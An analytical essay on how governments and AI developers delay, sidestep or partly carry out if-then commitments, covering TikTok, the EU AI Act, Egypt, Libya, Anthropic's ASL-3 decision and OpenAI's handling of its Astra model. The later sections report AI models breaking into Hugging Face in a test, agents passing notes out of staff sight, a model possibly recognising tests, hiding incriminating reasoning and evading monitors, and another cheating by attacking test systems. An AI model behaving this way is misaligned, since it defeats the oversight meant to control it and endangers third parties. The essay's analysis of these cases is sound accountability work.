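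The law listed two outcomes, a sale or a ban, and let the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. To do so, he had to certify to Congress that someone had identified a path to a sale, that there was evidence of significant progress towards it, and that binding legal agreements to complete it were in place.

The deadline passed without a sale. The next day Donald Trump took office and, without making that certification, ordered a 75-day pause on enforcement. According to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee, he ordered another 75 days on 4 April and 90 days on 19 June, then on 16 September extended the pause to 16 December. Nine days later he replaced that extension with a 120-day pause, which ran to 23 January 2026.

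The first pause was shorter than the extension Congress had allowed. Trump could lawfully have had more time if a binding deal had been in place, but he lacked the evidence of a coming sale that Congress required for the extension.

The statutory deadline never moved, although the memo describes the orders as extending it. Instead, Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce the law. PolicyRisk's *TikTok Must Sell to US or Lose App Updates by Year's End* notes that the September order also ruled out penalties for anything companies had done before it. App stores were therefore relying on a promise that the government would not punish them for breaking a law still in force. This also caused trouble for betting markets on a TikTok ban. Moving the deadline required an act of Congress. Senator Ed Markey proposed one, the *Extend the TikTok Deadline Act*, but Congress did not pass it.

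Few people could effectively challenge the pauses. TikTok and the app stores benefited from them, and American courts rarely let outsiders force the executive to enforce a law. Congress could have put pressure on the president but largely didn't. Critics outside government concentrated on the terms of the sale. On 18 September, FDD Action (2025), an advocacy group, urged the administration to ensure that any deal would remove TikTok's algorithm from Chinese Communist Party control.

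Trump approved a deal a week later. Under the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, a new American joint venture would run the US app. Americans would own a majority of the venture, and ByteDance and its affiliates would own less than 20 percent. Trump determined that this was a qualified divestiture. The sale was due to close on 22 January 2026, according to TechNave's *Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, and it closed that day, one day before the last pause expired.

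The delay was defensible, because Congress wanted a sale at least as much as a ban, and enforcing the ban in January 2025 would have cut off millions of users without producing a sale. But the threat of a ban was supposed to force a quick sale, and repeated pauses weakened that threat. ByteDance also kept control for just over a year past the deadline, although the law allowed an extension of at most 90 days. The official who postponed the response also decided whether the eventual deal satisfied the law.

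### The EU AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, includes an if-then commitment to the public. If an AI system falls into a high-risk category, its provider must meet requirements that address problems such as bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. The Act's Annex III lists one group of high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The requirements for this group were due to start on 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, were due to start a year later.

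No clause allowed those dates to be extended, but the EU's legislators could still change them by amending the law. The Commission asked them to do so in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It was published on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called "the very last minute".

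The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delays the duties for the Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Although this formally changes the text of the commitment, it counts here as a postponement because the EU still accepts that these systems are high-risk and mainly changed the dates on which the duties begin.

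The legislators pointed out that the technical standards, which show providers how to comply, were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified. The delays were a serious problem, since a company can't get a certificate if there is no assessment body to issue it. But national governments were responsible for setting up the authorities, and the same governments voted in the Council to postpone the duties because the authorities weren't ready. Late standards were also foreseeable, and the Act's drafters could have written an extension clause for them.

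The Commission's first draft came closer to such a clause. It tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. The draft's design would have ended the delay once its cause was gone, but companies can't plan around a date that depends on others' progress.

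The obvious objection is that systems will go on screening people for jobs and loans without yet having to meet the requirements. The European Parliament and Council presented their changes as consistent with the existing level of protection, which is hard to accept for the 16 months when it doesn't apply.

The delay will also last longer than 16 months for some systems. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The new regulation clarifies that one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt the whole model. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply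 by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for a private employer's recruitment tool.

The regulation weakened some rules, but it also added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The National Law Review warned companies against reading it as a broad pause. The procedure was also sound. The Commission proposed the change in 2026 and both legislative bodies approved it, whereas in 2003 the Council tried to rewrite its own recommendations without the Commission. Opponents could vote against the change, but the people the duties were meant to protect had no separate say.

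### When delay amounts to non-performance

An actor that postpones a promised response can always say the response is still coming. To judge whether the delay amounts to failing to keep the commitment, an observer can check whether there is a new date, whether anyone can hold the actor to it, and whether the harm continues in the meantime.

| Case | New date | Who could enforce it | What continued meanwhile |
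|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit procedures, 2003 | 2005 for both countries, but none for the Council's next step | Nobody, beyond the Council itself | Borrowing above the limit; France's debt rose from 58.2 percent of GDP in 2002 to 66.6 percent in 2005 |
| TikTok, 2025 | Five in succession | In practice, nobody | ByteDance's control of the app |
| AI Act, 2026 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Regulators and courts, unless the legislators amend the law again | Use of high-risk systems without the new duties |

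A sensible rule is to count a postponement as non-performance while it lasts if the harm continues and the actor either has no new date or can move the date at will. By this rule, Trump did not carry out the TikTok law between January 2025 and the sale. He always had a date, but he could change it by signing an order, and after the second or third change observers could learn very little from a new date.

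The Council also failed to perform in November 2003. France and Germany had a new date, but the ministers had promised to enforce the limit, and they set no date for doing so. France's later success doesn't change this, because the verdict concerns what the Council did. The 2006 notice to Germany ended the non-performance in that case, more than two years late.

The AI Act's new dates narrowly pass the test. They are law, and moving the old ones took eight months and the agreement of two institutions. But the legislators have now shown that they will move the dates, and they will face the same pressure in 2027 if the standards are late again. A recruitment tool that reaches the market just before the new deadline has no later date at which the duties must begin, so for that tool the delay is non-performance.

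The harm from a delay deserves the most weight when acting late can't undo it. A government that overspends for a year can repay the extra debt later, at some cost. But if an AI developer releases a dangerous model and promises safeguards in three months, anyone who gets weapons advice from it before then will still have that advice, even if the safeguards arrive on time. A firm new date is therefore a poor excuse for the developer unless it also withholds the model until the safeguards are in place.

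## Leaving open whether the trigger has fired

An actor that postpones its response has at least accepted that the trigger fired. It can escape the commitment more completely by never accepting this, as the finance ministers of 2003 partly did when they shelved the deficit procedure without ruling on whether France and Germany had failed to act. An actor can decline to make a determination, or define the trigger so narrowly that the facts fall outside it. It can also leave the question open and respond as promised anyway, which is much better for the people the commitment protects.

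### Egypt and the coup that nobody had to find

On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army deposed Mohamed Morsi, the country's elected president, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. American law restricts aid to any country whose "duly elected head of government is deposed by military coup", or by a coup in which the military plays a decisive role (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations*, 2025). Aid can resume once a democratically elected government takes office. In 2013 the restriction had no waiver, and *U.S. Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster* (Jahangiri and Aziz, 2013) put annual aid to Egypt at $1.5 billion.

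A reporter at the White House asked what there was to review, since "the army moved in, Morsi moved out". Jay Carney, the press secretary, called it "a complex and difficult issue with significant consequences", though the consequences were not part of the legal test.

After three weeks the administration concluded that it didn't have to decide. Jen Psaki, the State Department spokeswoman, defended this on 26 July in a briefing that Wittes (2013) reprinted in *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday*. She said that the law did not require a formal determination and that making one was not in the national interest. When pressed on whether the matter was settled and this was not a coup, she answered, "We have determined we're not going to make a determination".

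Psaki also said that a finding of a coup would be "a certain trigger", but under the clause the coup itself triggers the cut-off, with or without a formal finding. Somebody still has to judge whether a coup happened before officials can stop the money, and Congress had set no deadline or format for that judgment. The administration used this gap to treat the clause as inactive until it chose to declare a coup.

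Psaki's reasons for continuing the aid were Egypt's role in regional stability and the millions of Egyptians who had protested against Morsi. These may be good reasons for an exception, but they are poor reasons for having no view on whether a coup took place. One reporter conceded that the administration might have obeyed the letter of the law, and asked why it had not gone to Congress for a waiver or an exemption. Congress would probably have agreed, since from fiscal year 2014 it made funds for Egypt available, with conditions, "notwithstanding" other laws. The administration did use a waiver when it had one. In *Determination Pursuant to Section 7041(a)(1)(C)*, it waived a separate set of requirements for military aid to Egypt on national security grounds.

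A refusal to decide is hard to challenge, as the European Commission found at the Court of Justice in 2004. Opponents of aid to Egypt had to ask Congress to decide the question itself. An amendment in the Congressional Record (2013) would have applied the clause to Egypt by name. It listed six countries, including Fiji and Mali, where the United States had suspended aid after coups. The amendment did not become law.

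Officials also avoided the finding in countries other than Egypt. After soldiers arrested and exiled the president of Honduras in 2009, the State Department accepted that there had been a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup". When the army ousted Niger's president in 2010, the department pointed out that he had extended his own rule, which suggested that he was no longer "duly elected". In both cases, officials still suspended aid as if the clause applied. According to the Congressional Research Service, this had a similar effect but let them restart some programmes at their discretion.

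In the 2023 fiscal year, Congress added a national security waiver, partly to make the clause's application more consistent. The waiver let officials acknowledge a coup and still fund a programme they wanted to keep. The State Department first used it in 2024, to give maritime security aid to Gabon after applying the clause to the coup there.

### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 applies when a president sends forces into hostilities without authorisation. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw the forces within 60 days of the report unless Congress approves. The president can extend the 60-day limit by up to 30 days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

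On 21 March 2011 Obama reported that American forces had begun strikes in Libya. On 4 April the United States handed command to NATO and moved to a supporting role, in which it still carried out drone strikes and attacked air defences. By the sixtieth day, 20 May, the United States had not withdrawn and Congress had not voted to authorise the operation. In June the administration told Congress that the operation did not amount to "hostilities".

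The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, defended this position before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He did not dispute the limit itself, and in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011) he confirmed that the executive branch still considered it constitutional. Everything therefore depended on one word. The argument of Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, has four premises:

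1. Congress deliberately left "hostilities" undefined, and neither the courts nor later Congresses have defined it.
2. Its meaning therefore comes from practice. Since 1975 presidents have understood it as active exchanges of fire, with room to exclude limited operations.
3. The Libyan operation was limited in its mission, in the danger to American forces, in the risk of escalation and in the military means used.
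4. Congress passed the resolution to prevent another Vietnam, and Libya was far from that.

Koh concluded that the 60-day rule did not apply, but added that he might have concluded otherwise if any of the four limits had been absent.

Koh was right that the text does not define "hostilities". Senator Jacob Javits, one of its main sponsors, had admitted that the word was vague and said the decision would be the president's. But a House committee explained in its report that the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it was somewhat broader. Koh replied that the report gave no clear direction on what either term meant. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) quotes the report's next sentence, which seems clear enough. It extends hostilities to "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there is a clear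 and present danger of armed conflict.

Senator Richard Lugar then asked in writing whether American forces were engaged in an armed conflict in Libya. Koh answered that they were, for the purposes of international law, but maintained that "hostilities" was a distinct legal test. That is possible, but it meant arguing that an armed conflict fell outside a term chosen because it was broader than "armed conflict". Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, judged that Koh had arguably defeated a different objection, based on a clause about helping foreign forces, but was struggling with this one.

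The practice that Koh relied on began with a 1975 letter in which government lawyers defined hostilities as a situation in which units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". His precedents include Lebanon, where the Reagan administration denied that there were hostilities while repeated attacks killed four marines, and Grenada, where it never acknowledged hostilities although nearly twenty Americans died. These precedents could equally show that presidents reject the word whenever the clock is inconvenient. Just Security adds that it would be odd to prefer the executive branch's later views to those of the Congress that passed the law over a president's veto.

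Koh's best support on this point was that Congress had let the practice stand. Leaders of both parties, including the Republican Speaker, John Boehner, had said in June 2011 that the administration was within the law. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that the operations since 4 April were hostilities.

At the same hearing, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher objected to the argument about limited danger to American troops, saying that a powerful country could "pulverize" another from the air and call it neither hostilities nor war. Fisher also pointed out in *Libya and War Powers* (2011) that the Pentagon was paying troops an extra $225 a month for "imminent danger". Koh answered that troops in Greece and Indonesia received similar pay. He also argued that the phrase "into hostilities" shows that Congress was mainly worried about American forces. He may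 well be right, but it doesn't follow that an air campaign stops being hostilities when the other side can't shoot back.

The Vietnam War was also an air war, and Fisher recalled that the bombing of Cambodia, which involved no American ground troops or heavy casualties, had helped to drive the resolution through Congress. A 1980 Justice Department opinion, which Lugar quoted and Koh endorsed, addressed the law's purpose more directly. It held that the limit shifts the burden to the president to convince Congress that the operation is still needed. For that purpose a small operation should count as much as a large one, and Congress should be easier to persuade when the operation is small.

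Koh showed that the meaning of "hostilities" is unclear in borderline cases, but not that months of air strikes fall outside it. Obama had also chosen which lawyers would interpret the term. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had defended the start of the operation but did not agree that hostilities were absent, so, according to Fisher, Obama turned to Koh and the White House counsel.

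His successors have reused the argument. In November 2025 the Trump administration denied that its strikes on alleged drug boats were hostilities, arguing that the crews were too far away to endanger American personnel. On 1 May 2026, when the 60-day limit on the war with Iran expired, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", saying that no fire had been exchanged since a ceasefire on 7 April. Democrats replied that the naval blockade of Iran was continuing, as Axios reported in *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). An American destroyer had also fired on and disabled an Iranian ship on 19 April.

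A narrow definition still constrains the actor a little, because the actor's conduct has to fit it. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, observes that Trump, like his predecessors, combined generous readings of the law with changes to the pace and scope of operations. Obama could hardly have sent ground troops to Libya while relying on Koh's four limits. But courts have dismissed the lawsuits over the 60-day limit without ruling on the merits, so presidents have largely been able to judge their own compliance.

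### Anthropic and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them.

Before Anthropic activated ASL-3, all its models had run under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarding their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 raised both standards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aims as making models harder to use for catastrophic harm and preventing others from illicitly obtaining the weights. To block misuse, Anthropic added classifiers that screen what users type and what the model writes. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse,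 2025) reports that, to protect the weights against sophisticated non-state attackers, Anthropic also limited outbound traffic to prevent anyone from copying the entire model out of its systems.

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Doubt was therefore enough to trigger the safeguards, so Anthropic was following its policy when it installed them, not taking an unlisted option. It did not apply the stricter standard to every model, since it released the accompanying Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

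According to Anthropic (2026), the models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, or rule out that the models had reached the threshold. But passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky had pointed out this limit of easy tests in 2024.

Laboratory trials measure more directly whether a model helps novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks, although such models had outperformed experts on written benchmarks.

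The trial is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't translate into a large benefit for beginners doing lab work. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and it didn't measure the help that someone with more training might get. Its results also may not hold for later models. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial too and called the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In hindsight the safeguards on Opus 4 may have been unnecessary, but waiting for such a trial would have left the model without them in the meantime.

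How well the safeguards work is a separate question. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the policy made Anthropic's models more resistant than they would otherwise have been to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. He is unsure whether that was worth the effort. A critic replying to his post, who had spent only about five hours on the question, estimated that someone could still jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of work, too little to slow a serious weapons builder much. The critic accepted that the safeguards might still satisfy the ASL-3 commitment. Karnofsky also writes that staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it required stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access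 to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the commitment to pause. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it faced a "zone of ambiguity", in which models had clearly approached some thresholds but nobody could tell whether they had passed them. Anthropic could still install safeguards as a precaution, but it could not convince others to act on the basis of its own uncertainty.

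Karnofsky describes a grey zone between being unable to show that risks are low and being able to show that they are high. He thinks this zone may be vast. He also thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade the world. More than nine months after the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

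At ASL-3 a company could accept this, because the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost. The old policy said little about the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, but people generally understood them to require protecting a model's weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it enough to have much the same effect.

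Finding that a model had crossed the line would therefore have severely damaged the company and, in his view, done little to benefit the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove its cause.

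### Whether heavy consequences discredit triggers

The cost of a precaution can properly affect whether a company takes it, without affecting the evidence about whether the model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do harm worth 100. A safeguard that costs 5 is worth installing if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5 percent, while a pause that costs 80 is worth it only if that chance exceeds 80 percent. A company that puts the chance at 50 percent could reasonably install the safeguard, reject the pause, and say so openly.

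Under the old policy, Anthropic could not be that open and still comply. A model that might well be over the line was not "sufficiently far below" it, so an honest estimate of 50 percent would have required the full response. A company that wanted to avoid the pause without breaking its promise had to report a lower number. The rule about doubt worked well for ASL-3, but at ASL-4 it would have increased the pressure to report a lower number, because even an inconclusive test would have required a pause.

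Karnofsky's evidence is testimony about pressure, from someone who had been pushing for a year to change the policy. Egypt is better evidence that such pressure changes findings. The facts there were clear, but applying the clause would have ended aid that the administration badly wanted to keep. In 2020 and 2021 the State Department applied the same clause to Mali and Guinea, where the United States had less at stake. Other differences between the cases may explain part of the contrast, but it is what we would expect if Karnofsky is right.

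In Egypt and Libya, as at Anthropic, the party that would bear the consequence also decided whether the trigger had fired. His argument discredits this arrangement. A judge who loses nothing from a pause has less reason to understate what a model can do. But independence from the committed party isn't enough. In 2003 the finance ministers were judging other countries' deficits, and many still held back because they expected to need the same leniency.

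An impartial judge would remove the bias but would face the same inconclusive biology tests as Anthropic, so the commitment still has to specify what happens when nobody knows whether the trigger has fired. Outside bodies also have drawbacks, and Karnofsky worries that a company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer it had chosen itself.

His own remedy is to stop requiring a pause when the assessment is bad. The new policy instead requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the level of risk, whatever it is, and he expects this to make honesty easier. He is probably right. But reporting a high risk may still alarm the company's customers and regulators, so some of the pressure will remain, and the company no longer has to pause if the risk is high.

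An independent judge would not satisfy Karnofsky. He thinks a company that pauses alone while its rivals continue will usually achieve little, and an accurate finding would only make that pause harder to avoid. His objection is to the promised response, so it would apply even if every test were conclusive. The distortion he describes is a reason to have someone outside the company decide whether the trigger has fired, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have promised to pause.

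## Doing part of the promised response, or something else instead

A developer can accept that a trigger has fired, or may have, and still do only part of what it promised, or something of a different kind. The Obama administration did the latter when it answered chemical attacks first with aid to the rebels and then with a disarmament deal. In August 2026, OpenAI gave only part of its promised response to Astra, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. Its published policy listed a halt to development as the response, but OpenAI paused only some of the work and released the model within four weeks.

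### The clause on Critical cyber capability

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. For a model at this level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

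Read literally, "specified" means written down, so a company that has set out what a Critical standard requires has specified it, even if it has built nothing. The wording supports this reading slightly better for cybersecurity than for the other two fields, where the word "standards" is missing and OpenAI has to specify the actual safeguards. Because a document alone doesn't protect anyone, the requirement can also be read to mean that the safeguards must be in place.

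OpenAI's framework also requires models at the Critical level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development", whether or not the company plans to release them. Together, the two rules suggest a sensible sequence in which the company stops all work until it knows what adequate protection would be, then does only the work that has that protection.

It is also unclear when the duty to halt begins. The clause applies to a model that reaches the Critical threshold, but OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the framework that models "forecasted to reach" that level also need additional safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and can determine that a model has crossed the threshold, and the company's top leadership makes the final decision on what to do. OpenAI did not say whether it would halt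 work if it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's rule for ASL-3 was clearer, because doubt was enough to trigger it.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the release of Astra

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI says the group included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that it had made all the models less likely to refuse hacking requests for the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also hacked four other services. For months before the attack, the agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

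OpenAI's next concern was Astra, a model that took no part in the break-in. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It was introducing stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, and it paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework, and as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slow one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

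Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a broader pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other Astra workloads were still on hold. Some Astra training and testing continued because it met the new requirements. Forlini adds that smaller training runs, other research and customer product work also continued.

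If only the break-in prompted OpenAI's two-week pause in training, the pause was not a response to the Critical clause. The August post cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, linked the pause more closely to the break-in and said that the company had used the time to harden its training systems. Yet OpenAI had told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. Neither post gives dates for the two weeks, so some of the pause may have come before the finding of 7 August. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was carrying out the clause, although it would have reduced the risk from Astra whatever the motive.

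OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The first users were a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

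The evidence for the Critical finding was strong but not one-sided. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model without giving it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through a widely used browser's defences. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

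OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra was still below the threshold. The cases of Egypt and Libya, where officials avoided findings that would have had unwelcome consequences, suggest that it would try. One reason it didn't may be that finding Astra had reached the threshold would no longer disrupt its work much. By 1 September OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and restarted its largest run, and it released the model two days later. If the finding had meant stopping all work on Astra for months, OpenAI would have had far more reason to emphasize the targets that Astra failed to break.

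### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The verdict depends on when the duty to halt began and on what "specified" means.

| When the duty began | "Specified" means written down | "Specified" means in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, when OpenAI found that Astra had reached the threshold | Complied | Complied, if the safeguards were as good as OpenAI judged |
| 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule it out | Complied only if it already had a Critical standard | Gave part of the response, by pausing only the work that lacked the safeguards |

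The earlier date is the better one. The later date suits OpenAI best, but it is hard to defend because it would let a developer train a dangerous model at full speed for as long as its testers were undecided. If the trigger is the capability itself, as the coup was in the aid law, Astra had probably met it by early August, when its test results first alarmed the company. OpenAI also treated the uncertain result as a reason to act at once.

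The question then is whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by 7 August. The framework set a High standard for security but left the Critical one to be written later. The August notice refers to strengthened requirements, which OpenAI had begun to draw up after the break-in, so the company may have had an adequate security standard before it reached any conclusion about Astra. But the clause also requires safeguards, and OpenAI did not publicly explain what these had to achieve until 1 September. They must prevent malicious users from using Astra to attack hardened systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own.

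If OpenAI did not settle that standard until publishing it, it should have stopped all work on Astra for the 25 days before publication, and it restarted the large run four days too early. If it had settled the standard internally by 7 August, it was right to pause only the work that fell short. Outsiders can't tell which is true. They also had no updated framework to consult. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but was still rewriting it in August.

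Based on public information, OpenAI took an unlisted option. It acted before it was certain, which the clause did not clearly require, but stopped short of the required halt in development. It neither openly refused to comply nor invoked an exception. The framework has one that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To use it, OpenAI would have had to announce the adjustment publicly and still protect its model better than its rival did.

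Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the pause as a promise kept. He wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is true, but "take action" is a much weaker promise than "halt further development". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. She argued that the aim should be to give developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes.

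Her argument makes everything depend on whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI's evidence on this is mixed. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models nearly impossible hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra never tried this, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56 percent of the tests.

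The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with the Critical finding, was more alarmed than reassured by the second result. In *GPT-6 Astra* he argues that a sudden drop to zero may mean that the model has learned to recognise situations in which it would be caught. He cites OpenAI's measurements, in which Astra showed signs of recognising a test 9.6 percent of the time, against 2.8 percent for its predecessor. This doesn't prove that Astra would misbehave when unobserved. A model that had become better behaved would also score zero, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI added a note to the system card on 9 September saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

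The safeguard that should catch such behaviour has also become weaker in one respect. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, based on an internal report that it published only in summary. It was right to disclose the weakness, but OpenAI itself wrote the standard, tested the model against it and decided that the model had passed.

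Commercial pressure makes this arrangement less comfortable, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort, but told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on "market pressures and how hard it is to verify alignment internally". There is some evidence that OpenAI's standard is more than a formality, since the company later decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

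The choice between readings can also have legal consequences. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated a new California law by releasing a coding model in breach of its own safety commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars. A developer that may have to defend its conduct in court has a reason to write down which reading it is following before it acts. OpenAI did not do this in its notice of 7 August.

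### Restricted release

OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited access to its most advanced cyber functions, first to a small group of testers and then to vetted security workers through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the public version completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 percent. The Daybreak Blue version is still restricted, and it fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a separate test covering a wider range of hacking.

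The restriction makes work harder for people who defend computer systems. A security team often has to build an attack to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a team without special access can't use Astra for this. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work. A complete halt would have hurt defenders more, because none of them would have had the model.

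Anthropic had already gone further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The company gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public or shelving it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that it had the skills of an advanced security researcher. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic refused to release it publicly until safeguards could control its most dangerous abilities.

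This looks like the Astra case, but two months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so restricted access could not be a substitute for a promised pause. It would count as an unlisted option only if another part of the February policy had required a different response to the model's hacking skills. Otherwise Anthropic was taking a voluntary precaution. That would be to its credit, but Anthropic could also end the restriction at any time without breaking a commitment.

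In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos to the public, so there were two versions with different safeguards. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release. By September it was relaxing some of the limits. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session.

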